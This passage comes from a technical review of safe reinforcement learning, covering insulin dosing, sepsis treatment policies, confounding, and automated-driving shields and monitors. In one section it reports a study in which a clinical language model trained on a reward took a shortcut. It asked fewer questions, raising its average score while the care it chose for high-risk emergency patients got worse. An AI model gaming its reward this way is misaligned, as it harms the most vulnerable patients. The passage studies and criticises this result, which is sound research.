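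After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm stops exploring and runs the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. The allowance D can be large because a small change in one action may alter everything that follows, so the safe set grows in small steps. For example, suppose there are 12 decisions with a cost of at most 1 each, and the smoothness limits and noise level are also 1. Changing every action by 0.01 then requires an allowance of 1.56, out of a possible total cost of 12.

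With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs during learning has an expected cost of at most d, and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The cost of a single episode can still exceed d, because the bound applies only to expected cost. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and known limits on how sharply the costs and the system's behaviour can change.

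If those limits are wrong, δ no longer describes the risk. Suppose a hospital knows that the bleeding risk at an infusion rate of 10 is 1%, accepts a risk of up to 3%, and assumes that the risk rises by at most 0.5 percentage points per unit. It then treats rates up to 14 as safe. If the risk actually stays at 1% up to a rate of 12 and then rises by 5 percentage points per unit, it is 11% at 14. The hospital would not discover this by collecting more records at a rate of 10.

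A Gaussian process gives no warning of a sudden change either. With a fixed kernel, its standard deviation depends on where the data lie and not on the outcomes observed there, so it can be small just beyond the change. A more cautious assumption of 5 points per unit would have been correct but would have extended the safe region only to 10.4.

As and colleagues tested a version with a Gaussian process and a neural-network version that learns from camera images. On Safety-Gym and RWRL, two collections of simulated control tasks, the neural-network version had far fewer violations than other methods. The theorem applies to a neural network only if its uncertainty estimates are reliable. Recovery-based shields that use a Gaussian process to predict an action's effects depend on the same kind of assumption. Some of the earlier shields that Goodall and Belardinelli cite work this way, but RECREG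 counts visits or uses neural networks.

### Safety at every update

A learning system can also control risk by limiting how its policy changes. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, require every intermediate policy to meet limits on expected cost. Let θ be the policy's parameters, V₀(θ) minus its expected return, and Vⱼ(θ) its expected cost of type j minus the limit, so a safe policy has Vⱼ ≤ 0. The algorithm moves θ in the direction ξ that is closest to −∇V₀, the direction in which the return rises fastest, subject to

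αVⱼ + ∇Vⱼ · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0 for every j.

When a cost is far below its limit, Vⱼ is very negative and the policy can move freely towards the limit. When the cost reaches the limit, Vⱼ is 0 and the cost may not rise. The last term leaves a margin for errors because the algorithm has only estimates of the costs and their slopes.

Those estimates come from importance sampling, and a concentration inequality bounds their errors. If total cost lies between −1 and 1, about 2,950 episodes of the current policy are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The general bound requires many more episodes if they come from old policies, because it allows for the largest possible importance weight. If each action has a probability of at least 0.1 and an episode has five decisions, it requires 10¹⁰ times as many episodes as the current policy would need. A second bound covers old policies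 that resemble the current one. If the largest possible weight is only 1.65, fewer than three times as many episodes as the current policy would need are enough.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes are needed for an update to a safe policy to produce another safe policy with any probability the user chooses. This probability applies to one update, so the risk of at least one unsafe policy grows with the number of updates, as it did with the number of rounds in Daedalus. The proof also requires every policy to give every action a probability above some minimum ν, so these policies can't rule out a dangerous action completely, as a shield could. If ν is 0.001, a policy that faces the same dangerous action at 100 decisions will take it at least once with a probability of more than 9%.

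The algorithm also converges to policies that no small permitted change can improve, though they may not be the best overall. In the tests, which simulated a navigation task and balancing a pole on a moving cart, the algorithm did better than existing methods.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

Another approach starts with a fixed policy and certifies the states from which it behaves safely. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) sample many trajectories of the policy and label each one safe or unsafe. They then fit a *barrier certificate*, a function that is at least 0 for states it classes as safe and negative for the rest. Because each label covers a whole trajectory, the labels can capture rules such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed.

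The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a theory about solutions fitted to random samples. Its standard form covers convex problems and requires more samples as the number of adjustable coefficients grows. If a fit with one coefficient agrees with all of about 300 samples, then with 95% confidence it has at most a 1% chance of failing on a new sample. With ten coefficients, the same guarantee requires about 1,570 samples, because a more flexible function overfits more easily.

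Prashant and Easwaran fit a strict certificate that tolerates few violations and a looser one that tolerates more. States that pass only the looser one are tentatively unsafe. A neural network generates more such states, and the policy then trains on them. In tests on standard Gymnasium environments, this method narrowed the gap between the two limits on the violation rate much more effectively than random exploration or random disturbances.

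The method needs no model of the system, but it assumes that every starting state is safe and that trajectories during deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. Further training changes the policy and therefore the distribution, so the updated policy needs a new certificate based on new trajectories.

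## Treatment planning in medicine

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the Seldonian framework with a simulated insulin experiment in which the harm to avoid was low blood sugar. The experiment shows what a high-confidence algorithm can achieve in medicine when nearly all its assumptions hold.

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so many of them inject a dose before each meal. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which damages health in the long run. Too large a dose can cause confusion, coma or death. A program called a bolus calculator works out the dose, typically as

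dose = carbohydrates in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF.

A doctor adjusts the settings CR and CF for each person. With CR = 10 and CF = 20, someone whose blood sugar is 40 mg/dL above target needs 8 units of insulin for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate.

Each trajectory in the experiment is one simulated day, and the program draws the settings once a day from a range. The importance weight therefore has only one factor, so it can't grow exponentially as it does over a long hospital stay.

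The algorithm chooses among a few candidate ranges. It scores each day for low blood sugar, computes a lower bound on each candidate's average score, and compares each lower bound with an upper bound for the current range. The bounds use Student's t, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian. It divides δ equally among the bounds, which lets it test every candidate on the same data. With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, each of the ten bounds has an error probability of 0.005. The algorithm selects the passing candidate with the best estimated return, which also counts high blood sugar.

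In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a change that made low blood sugar more common, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 1.5%. It found improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues compared it with a standard method that used importance sampling in a similar way but had no safety test. That method often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar, because it chose the policy with the highest estimate.

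### What the simulators leave open

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* rebuilds this experiment with an open-source simulator. Many of the simulator's 30 virtual patients reach physically impossible blood sugar levels within a few hours at any reasonable settings, so the developers chose adult#008, whose blood sugar was less volatile. This makes sense for a tutorial, but it leaves out the patients for whom the simulator, the dosing or both work worst.

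In this version, the doctor starts with a square of possible settings, with CR from 5 to 15 and CF from 15 to 25, and the algorithm searches for a smaller square inside it. When the developers left the size free, the algorithm shrank the square until only a few recorded days fell inside. Penalising small squares didn't fully solve the problem, so they fixed the area at one third of the original. With 2,500 recorded days, about 830 fall inside any such square, and their estimator amounts to averaging the scores on those days.

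The safety score has a flaw that the guarantee can't correct. If blood sugar leaves the range from 36 to 350 mg/dL, the simulation stops and the rest of the day gets the worst possible score. The published code does this for the low-blood-sugar score too, so when blood sugar rises above 350 mg/dL, the rest of the day counts as extremely low blood sugar. A constraint on this score therefore limits a mixture of low blood sugar and very high blood sugar.

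Real days are also less independent than simulated ones. Thomas and colleagues note that repeated moderate episodes of low blood sugar make later ones harder to notice. A policy could make future days more dangerous without any single day's record showing it. People also exercise, fall ill and misjudge their meals.

The experiment is good evidence for the algorithm, but it doesn't support any particular insulin dose. Thomas and colleagues make the same distinction and don't propose to use their policies on patients. Other insulin controllers that use control theory, such as the Medtronic 670G, have succeeded in clinical use.

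### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

In sepsis, doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to raise blood pressure with vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for these decisions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They used about 17,000 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital.

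They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. The 25 actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressors. Satija and colleagues later used the same numbers of states and actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 candidate models and used weighted importance sampling with the bootstrap to estimate how each model's policy would perform on held-out patients. They chose the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. As with the 20 dosing rules earlier, the highest of 500 bounds is likely to be too high, so they evaluated the chosen policy on a second database of about 79,000 admissions not used in the choice. Its estimated return was again higher than the doctors', and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

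The second database deals with the selection problem, but it shares the other weaknesses of the first. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients and disputed the claim that it had learned optimal strategies. In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues asked whether such a system has every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation effectively depends on, and whether the policy would behave as intended with new patients. Three of the five researchers who developed the AI Clinician also co-wrote these guidelines, so this was partly self-criticism. Komorowski and colleagues explained their method further in 2019, but this could not supply variables missing from the records.

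Clinical testing has still not caught up. Prospective evaluations, which follow patients forward from the start of a study, are scarce according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026). In this narrative review's account, acute-care studies commonly train on one or two intensive-care databases and compare estimated returns. The review includes no systematic count, so the extent of the scarcity is unclear. There are exceptions outside sepsis. For instance, Moore and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning controller for the anaesthetic propofol on human volunteers as early as 2010.

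### How few records match a new policy

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 sepsis records with ten decisions each, and a new policy recommends exactly one action in every state. If doctors chose that action half the time, a record matches the policy on all ten decisions with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 20 records match. Ordinary importance sampling gives each of them a weight of 1,024 and the rest a weight of 0.

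Even if those 20 patients were a fair sample of all patients and 18 of them survived, the exact 95% lower bound on survival would be 72%. So the hospital couldn't show that the new policy beats doctors whose patients survive 80% of the time.

| Doctors agree at each decision | Records that match throughout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 70% | 565 |
| 80% | 2,150 |
| 90% | 7,000 |
| 95% | 12,000 |

The hospital can thus evaluate a policy well only if that policy closely resembles what doctors already do. Zhao suggests using the distance between the proposed policy and the doctors' policy as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested.

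A high overall match rate can still be misleading. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time on mild cases and 50% on severe ones. About 3,500 mild cases then match the policy throughout, but only ten severe ones do. The effective sample size for the whole database is 39, and the hospital has only those ten patients from which to learn how the policy treats severe sepsis. Zhao therefore recommends checking the overlap separately in every clinically important state.

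Under the conditions described earlier, the per-decision and marginalised estimators can recover some information from partial matches.

### Estimating what doctors would have done

Researchers have to estimate the probabilities of doctors' decisions, and any error goes straight into the weights.

Suppose doctors stopped vasopressors in 2 of 400 visits to some state, and a new policy always stops them there. The estimated probability of stopping is 0.5%, so each of the two visits gets a weight of 200. An exact 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, so the correct weight could be anywhere from about 56 to 1,650. Smaller errors matter too, because they multiply. If the estimated probabilities are 10% too low at each of ten decisions, the weight of the whole trajectory is 2.9 times too high.

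Doctors' habits can also make the product wrong even when every estimate is right. Suppose half the doctors in the heparin hospital always raise the rate, the other half always hold it, and each patient keeps the same doctor. Counting gives a raise a probability of 1/2 at every decision, so for a policy that always raises the rate, a stay with ten raises gets a weight of 1,024. The correct weight is 2, because half of all stays contain only raises.

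In that example the average weight would be 512 instead of 1, and the hospital would notice. Milder habits may go undetected. The margin in Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality allows for chance in which patients arrive and how they respond, but not for incorrect weights.

### Reasons that are missing from the records

An unrecorded reason for a treatment, such as how ill a patient looks, *confounds* the comparison between treatments if it also affects survival. Comparisons of sepsis treatments are especially prone to this because, as Zhao points out, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture.

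The following numbers describe patients who all have the same recorded state. The vasopressor helps everyone, but doctors give it mostly to those who look very ill:

| Appearance (not recorded) | Share of patients | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Less ill | 50% | 20% | 95% | 90% |

In the records, 67% of treated patients and 82% of untreated patients survive, so the drug appears harmful. Under the doctors' treatment decisions, 74.5% of patients survive overall. A policy that never gives the drug has an estimated survival rate of 82%, but its true rate is 70%.

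More data make this mistake look more certain, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value, 82%. With a weight of 2 for each untreated patient, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound on survival under the policy that never gives the drug is 71% with 500 records, 78.5% with 5,000 and 81% with 50,000. With 5,000 records, the hospital would certify this policy as better than the doctors', although more patients would die under it.

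Tighter inequalities and larger databases can't solve this problem because they address only sampling error. Pessimistic algorithms don't solve it either. They penalize actions with few records, but half the patients in this example went without the drug, so neither giving nor withholding it is rare in the data.

### Widening the interval for confounding

A sensitivity analysis measures how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn a result. In a common version, the user chooses a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1 and assumes that the unrecorded information can multiply or divide the odds of a treatment by at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means there is no confounding.

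In the records, patients are equally likely to receive the drug or not. With Γ = 2, each patient's true odds of not receiving it lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. The true probability is then between 1/3 and 2/3, so the weight is between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2.

To find the lowest survival rate consistent with these limits, the analyst gives the untreated patients who died the largest weight, 3, and reduces the survivors' weights so that the average stays at 2. Untreated patients who died make up 9% of all records, so the estimated death rate is 9% × 3 = 27%, and survival is 73%. Giving them the smallest weight, 1.5, gives the highest survival rate.

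| Γ | Possible survival if nobody gets the drug |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 77.5% to 85% |
| 2 | 73% to 86.5% |
| 4 | 55% to 89% |

The doctors' survival rate is 74.5%, so the claim that withholding the drug is better fails once Γ exceeds about 1.8. The true value of Γ here is 4, because doctors' odds of withholding the drug are 1 to 4 for patients who look very ill and 4 to 1 for the others. The interval for Γ = 4 contains the true rate of 70%.

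These ranges assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, the hospital would widen the ranges at both ends to allow for chance. More records would reduce only the added width.

Analysts cannot estimate Γ from the records because it depends on variables that were not recorded. They sometimes gauge it by removing a recorded variable, such as blood pressure, and measuring how much the estimated odds change. If an unrecorded variable would have to matter more than blood pressure to reverse the result, the result is fairly robust. Choosing Γ is still a judgement, so the final interval's confidence level no longer comes from the data alone. But reporting this interval is more honest than reporting a narrow one that assumes Γ = 1 without saying so.

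Long treatments make the ranges much wider. If doctors choose each action with an estimated probability of 1/2, the estimated weight after ten decisions is 1,024. With a Γ of only 1.5, the correct weight can be anywhere from 165 to 9,500.

### Late rewards and repeated visits

Survival after 90 days matters to patients, but it is a difficult reward to learn from. The treatment decisions may cover only a few days in intensive care. Events over the following weeks add noise, and differences in later hospital care also change the outcome. If two treatments differ by two percentage points in survival, showing which is better with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 7,500 patients on each, even when doctors assign treatments at random.

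Researchers can use earlier signals instead, but these can reward the wrong behaviour. Zhao warns that rewarding shorter stays can encourage doctors to discharge patients too soon. Combining several signals requires weighting them, which is a value judgement. If a small change in the weights leads to a very different policy, Zhao argues, the study has revealed a problem with the reward and hasn't identified a best treatment. The review also advises against using a large penalty to represent a treatment that doctors must never give, because an algorithm may still select that treatment if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

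Repeated visits create a simpler problem. Suppose the hospital's 500 stays come from 100 patients with five stays each. Some patients respond badly to heparin every time, so their five results aren't five independent samples. If patients don't affect one another, the hospital can average each patient's stays and use the 100 averages. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 0.055 to 0.122. Splitting the data by stay would also cause an error, because the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

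### A better average with worse emergency care

A reward can also encourage shortcuts in systems that gather information before they act. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model on simulated cases in which it could ask about one finding at a time before it had to choose an action. Its reward was the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

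On a task about chest and abdominal complaints, training on this reward raised the average value from 0.251 to 0.285, but for high-risk patients the average fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Training also reduced the average number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best possible strategy uses about 3.9. In one emergency, the best strategy is to check four findings and start emergency treatment. The trained model most often admitted the patient after one question, without emergency treatment.

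Only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so their decline reduced the overall average by just 0.002. The result illustrates a danger, but two cases are too few to show how common it is. The same pattern appeared in a medication-refill task with seven high-risk cases, where further training raised the average from 0.318 to 0.431 while the value for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

Murphy and Saenz also tried rewarding each question according to how much it reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the first task, this raised the average to 0.313 and kept the high-risk value at 0.157, close to its starting value. On the refill task, it didn't prevent the decline.

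None of these training methods provides a confidence guarantee, and a lower bound on the average value wouldn't have revealed the problem. The user would need a separate constraint for high-risk patients, or one of the tail measures described earlier. If 1 in 30 patients is high-risk, the Hoeffding margin for that group alone is about 5.5 times as wide as the margin for all patients.

### Harm between check-ups

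Many treatment models divide time into fixed steps and check the patient only at each step. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, also consider what happens between steps. Their policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check, with at most K treatment periods between checks.

At each check, the policy must satisfy

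g(x) + L · h ≤ 0.

Here g(x) is positive when the patient's state x is unsafe, h is an upper limit on how far x can move before the next check, and L limits how quickly g can change. A longer wait makes h larger, so a patient close to the danger level needs an earlier check. Wang and colleagues prove that if this condition holds with probability at least 1 − α/(2K) at every check, the patient stays safe the whole time with probability at least 1 − α.

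The safety margin required by the theorem can be very large. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, each check has an error probability of about 0.3%. If the hospital knows only the average size of the random disturbances to a patient's condition, the theorem requires h to allow for disturbances 320 times that size. Wang and colleagues instead used a constant margin in their experiments. They also propose estimating h from the difference between consecutive measurements. But if a patient's condition worsens and recovers between two measurements, that difference won't show the temporary decline, which the theorem is meant to cover.

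The approach was tested in a simulator of one representative patient, built from the MIMIC-III sepsis records. The patient was considered safe if lactate, a marker of poor blood supply to the tissues, stayed below a limit. With K = 8, a constrained learning method kept the patient safe in all 500 runs when it chose the timing of its checks, but in only 0.6% of runs when the checks were equally spaced. A second constrained method kept the patient safe in 99.6% of runs with chosen timing and 4.6% with equal spacing. Two methods without a safety constraint kept the patient safe in only 25.8% and 3.2% of runs, respectively, even when they could choose the timing.

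These results support flexible timing, but "safe" has a weak meaning here. Wang and colleagues set the lactate limit at 8.5 mmol/L, although they acknowledge that doctors consider values above 2 abnormal and that values above 4 are associated with a significantly higher risk of death. They also counted violations only after a critical time, marked at 20 hours in their plots. In this main experiment, they did not test whether the policy would protect a real patient, or even a different simulated one.

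### From old records to trials

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy on a ladder with six rungs. For the heparin hospital, the questions might be these:

| Rung | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Does a recorded rate change mean that the patient actually received it? |
| Identification | Do the records contain the doctors' reasons and enough examples of each choice? |
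| Estimation | Is the lower bound for the new policy above the doctors' 0.70? |
| Stress testing | Does the result hold after surgery, or with Γ = 1.5? |
| Prospective study | Do patients do better when doctors receive the advice? |
| Lifecycle | Is this still true after the laboratory changes its clotting test? |

Confidence bounds based on old data belong in the third step. A hospital that starts with them may get a precise answer to the wrong question. For the second step, Zhao recommends testing policies on data from later years and other hospitals, because a random split of one database hides changes in practice.

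The prospective stage can proceed in steps. After replaying old cases and testing the policy on records from elsewhere, the hospital can run it silently, producing recommendations for current patients that nobody sees. A silent trial may reveal that a test result arrives too late to use, or that the policy suggests doses no doctor would give. It can't show whether the advice helps, because no one acts on it. Next, the hospital can show the advice to a few doctors and then run a controlled trial.

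If the hospital assigns "raise" or "hold" at random with known probabilities, it doesn't have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, and unrecorded reasons can't influence the choice. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise each person repeatedly, for example every time a phone app might send an exercise reminder. This suits low-risk advice, but for dangerous drugs, frequent randomisation may be unethical, and doctors can randomise only between treatments they already consider reasonable.

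### When doctors override the advice

Even a trial of the right policy may not measure that policy alone, because doctors can accept, change, delay or ignore its recommendations. Patients then receive a mixture of the program's decisions and the doctors', which Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. A lower bound for the program's policy alone doesn't apply to this mixture.

In the earlier heparin example, the new policy helps most patients but harms the one in ten who has had a recent operation. If doctors always follow it, the overall average is 0.752. If they override it for every patient with a recent operation, the average rises to 0.772. But if they follow it for those patients and override it for half of the others, the average falls to 0.716.

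Doctors' overrides can make a policy safer or remove most of its benefit, depending on whether the doctors recognise its mistakes. Tired staff may dismiss good warnings along with bad ones, and others may accept a wrong dose because a computer suggested it. Zhao recommends recording how the advice appeared on screen, how long doctors took to respond and when they overrode it. The hospital can then evaluate the treatment patients actually received. Doctors' decisions also become the next set of training data, so the behaviour policy in next year's records will reflect the program's influence.

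## Automated driving

The usual design for automated driving pairs a learned policy with a baseline of hand-written rules. The learned policy proposes a manoeuvre, such as turning now or waiting, and the baseline takes over whenever confidence in the proposal is too low. This switch is automatic because there is only a fraction of a second to override the proposal, whereas a doctor who doubts a computer's advice usually has time to override it.

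Driving researchers can rarely certify a learned policy from recorded drives. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 200 during a 20-second left turn. If the learned policy is only 10% more likely than the recorded one to choose each recorded action, the importance weight of the whole turn is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Researchers therefore mostly check single decisions while the car is moving.

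### Falling back on a rule-based planner

According to *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving Based on Data-Driven Risk Quantification* (2024), a learned policy needs protection because reinforcement learning has to try actions out and its neural networks are black boxes. In the traffic simulations of *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), adding simple hand-written safety rules to a learned policy reduced its collision rate from 2% to 4% down to 0%, with almost no loss of speed.

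In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (2021), Cao, Xu and colleagues have a rule-based policy control the car by default. A learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to have difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. They calculate this confidence using the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the standard central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent samples is nearly normally distributed. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination performed better than either policy alone.

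Like the semi-safe algorithms described earlier, this method can miss rare harm. After 30 roundabout passes without a crash, the normal approximation would give zero uncertainty, although at 95% confidence the crash rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use ten neural networks instead of the theorem. Their task is a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights, in a driving simulator called CARLA. The baseline planner generates seven candidate paths, discards those that would hit another vehicle on its predicted course, and takes the best of the rest. If none is left, it brakes. The learned policy chooses among the same options, ten times a second, as follows:

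1. Train ten networks from different random starting points. Each recorded step goes to each network with probability 0.8, so no two networks train on quite the same data.
2. For every manoeuvre, count the networks that give it a higher value than the baseline's choice. The manoeuvre with the highest count becomes the proposal.
3. Carry out the proposal if its average value is at least the baseline's, if the share of networks favouring it exceeds a threshold, and if training has used both manoeuvres in similar situations often enough.
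4. Otherwise, do what the baseline would do.

Each value assumes that the baseline takes over after the manoeuvre. If the values were exact, a car that left the baseline only for manoeuvres with a higher value could not do worse than the baseline overall. This standard theorem is the best argument for the claim by Zhou and colleagues that their method guarantees to outperform the baseline. But the values are estimates, and the theorem doesn't cover their errors.

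In tests of 1,000 attempts at each stage of training, the combination's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% and stayed above the baseline throughout. The learned policy alone needed about 120,000 training steps to match the baseline.

A success rate of 94.8% means 52 failures in 1,000 left turns. Both the success rate and the reward treat a collision and a five-second standstill as equal failures. The reward is 1 for a completed turn and 0 for either failure. A baseline that got stuck in 32% of turns and crashed in 1% would score lower than a policy that never got stuck but crashed in 5%, so a higher score doesn't show that the car is safer.

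### Agreement among networks is not a confidence level

The ten networks have the same structure, the same reward and mostly the same data, so they can all make the same mistake, and there is no proven limit on how often this happens. If eight of them favour turning now, the probability that turning is the better choice is therefore not necessarily 0.8.

A concentration bound does provide such a limit if its assumptions hold. If the car had tried the turn in 40 independent, comparable situations and succeeded in 36, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% lower bound of 0.71 on its success rate, just above the rate of about 0.67 at which the tests started.

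Examples from Zhou and colleagues also suggest that disagreement among the ten estimates is a weak signal. They examined three situations that had been used in training 431 times, 38 times and never. The variance of the estimates was 0.005, 0.013 and 0.017, respectively, so the situation without any data looked only slightly more uncertain than the one with 38 uses.

The minimum training count in step 3 helps to make up for this, and the method performed better with it. However, the count can't serve as the sample size in a concentration bound, because it goes up each time training reuses an example, so a single near miss replayed 80 times adds 80 to the count. Zhou and colleagues set both thresholds by hand, and performance tended to fall when the required count was above 80.

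Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach on the road in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their method learns from data that the car collects as it drives and needs no lengthy training beforehand. It uses what they call the worst confidence value, and they claim "guaranteed continuous improvement", meaning that more training never worsens performance.

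The method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of testing, both in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and was demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. In an account published by Tsinghua University, Cao Zhong reports that the cars' performance kept improving as mileage and data increased.

Road tests can reveal problems that a simulator may miss, such as slow sensors or imprecise steering, but they are much weaker evidence for a guarantee. If a car completed 300 test drives and never did worse than the default policy, the true share of drives on which it does worse could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Serious crashes happen on far fewer than 1% of drives, so 300 drives are too few to support a guarantee about them.

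### How well the warnings work

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) tested whether ten networks can detect situations that were missing from training. Each network's output includes a fixed random component, which helps keep the networks' estimates different where there are no data. The researchers trained the networks to drive a 16-metre truck on a simulated three-lane, one-way highway.

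The measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ten value estimates divided by their mean. In ordinary test drives it settled at around 0.01, so the researchers set the limit at 0.02. The truck may take only actions whose uncertainty is below the limit, and it brakes hard if there are none.

The next tests used situations that were absent from training. Oncoming vehicles raised the uncertainty above 0.2, ten times the limit. In another test, a car stood still 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, with slower traffic blocking the adjacent lane. The networks gave the highest value to keeping the same speed, which would have caused a crash. But the uncertainty passed the limit as soon as the stationary car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time. With a standard network that had no uncertainty estimate, the truck braked too late and collided.

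The margin was much smaller in the third case, where a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane the truck was about to enter. The uncertainty of changing lanes was just over 0.025, so a limit of 0.03 would have allowed the lane change, which would probably have caused a collision. The method does not determine in advance which limit is low enough, since the researchers chose 0.02 from drives without any such surprises.

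These demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how often it misses dangers or raises false alarms. The fallback may itself be dangerous, for instance if another truck is following closely. Hoel and colleagues don't claim a guarantee, which they expect would require a separate safety layer underneath.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) reports the missing error rates for a different kind of monitor, one that uses the learned policy's value estimates as input instead of the traffic itself. The monitor groups situations with similar estimates and records which groups a drive has passed through. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) uses this record to predict whether the drive will end in a collision.

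On two standard control problems, the monitor predicted every violation. Its results on a simulated three-lane highway were more modest. After training on 4,000 drives, the researchers tested it on 1,000 more:

| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 46 |
| No alarm | 19 | 895 |

The monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. With 59 collisions in the test, the exact 95% interval for the share it detects is about 54% to 79%. The alarm came three time steps before the collision on average, but only one step before it in some drives. The researchers let every drive continue to its end, so they didn't test whether braking at the alarm would have prevented the collision.

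On a real road, most of the monitor's alarms would be false. In the test, 5.9% of drives ended in a collision. If only 1 in 10,000 did, and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 720 would be correct. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

The monitor sounds the alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the collision probability exceeds 50%. This interval comes from the spread of the decision trees' predictions, divided by the square root of the number of trees. Growing four times as many trees would roughly halve the interval's width without any new driving data. The interval therefore measures how precisely the forest has computed its average prediction, and can exclude the true collision probability far more than 5% of the time.

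### A guarantee for one intersection

A model of the traffic can provide a real guarantee, at least within the model. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, considered a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights, where the car may meet another car, a pedestrian or both. Their requirement was that the car should complete the turn without a collision with a probability above 0.9999. The method has four steps:

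1. Divide all positions and speeds into a grid, in steps of 2 metres and of 1 or 2 m/s.
2. For every state and action, compute the highest probability of completing the turn safely if the best possible actions follow.
3. Allow only the actions for which this probability exceeds 0.9999.
4. Train a neural network to choose among the allowed actions so as to finish quickly. If no action is allowed, take the safest one.

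They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning received a penalty for collisions but had no restrictions on its actions:

| Road users to avoid | Policy | Collision rate | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Hand-written rules | 0.05% | 41.8 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.63% | 22.7 |
| | Restricted reinforcement learning | 0% | 17.2 |
| Car | Hand-written rules | 2.18% | 26.6 |
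| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.20% | 14.8 |
| | Restricted reinforcement learning | 0% | 22.4 |
| Both | Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| | Restricted reinforcement learning | 0% | 28.5 |

The restricted policy had no collisions and was faster than the hand-written rules in every scenario. Choosing at random among the allowed actions also caused no collisions but took 76 to 87 steps, so the restriction kept the car safe and learning made it faster. Larger collision penalties couldn't achieve the same result. When the penalty was five times the reward for finishing, the car learned to stay where it was.

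The probability of 0.9999 is for a safe turn in a known model, and it has no δ because the method doesn't estimate the model from data. The simulations also can't confirm a probability this high. With no collisions in 10,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 3 in 10,000, three times what the requirement allows.

The proof has gaps even within the model. Step 3 tests each action separately, so small risks can add up over a turn, as they can with other shields. For the scenario with both road users, Bouton and colleagues allowed only actions that were acceptable for the car and the pedestrian when each was considered separately, because a joint model would have had more than 23 million states, compared with about 162,000 for the car alone. They also suggest a stricter threshold to compensate for the grid's rounding errors, but don't work out how strict it should be.

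The assumptions about other people matter more. The simulated driver always yields to a crossing pedestrian, gives way when turning left, and otherwise follows a standard formula, with acceleration varying randomly by up to 1 m/s². The automated car also knows which way the other car will turn. If one real driver in 1,000 ignored the right of way, and one in ten such encounters ended in a collision, these drivers alone would cause 1 collision in 10,000 turns, the entire permitted risk. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee carries over to real traffic only if the model is conservative.

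### How many miles a death rate requires

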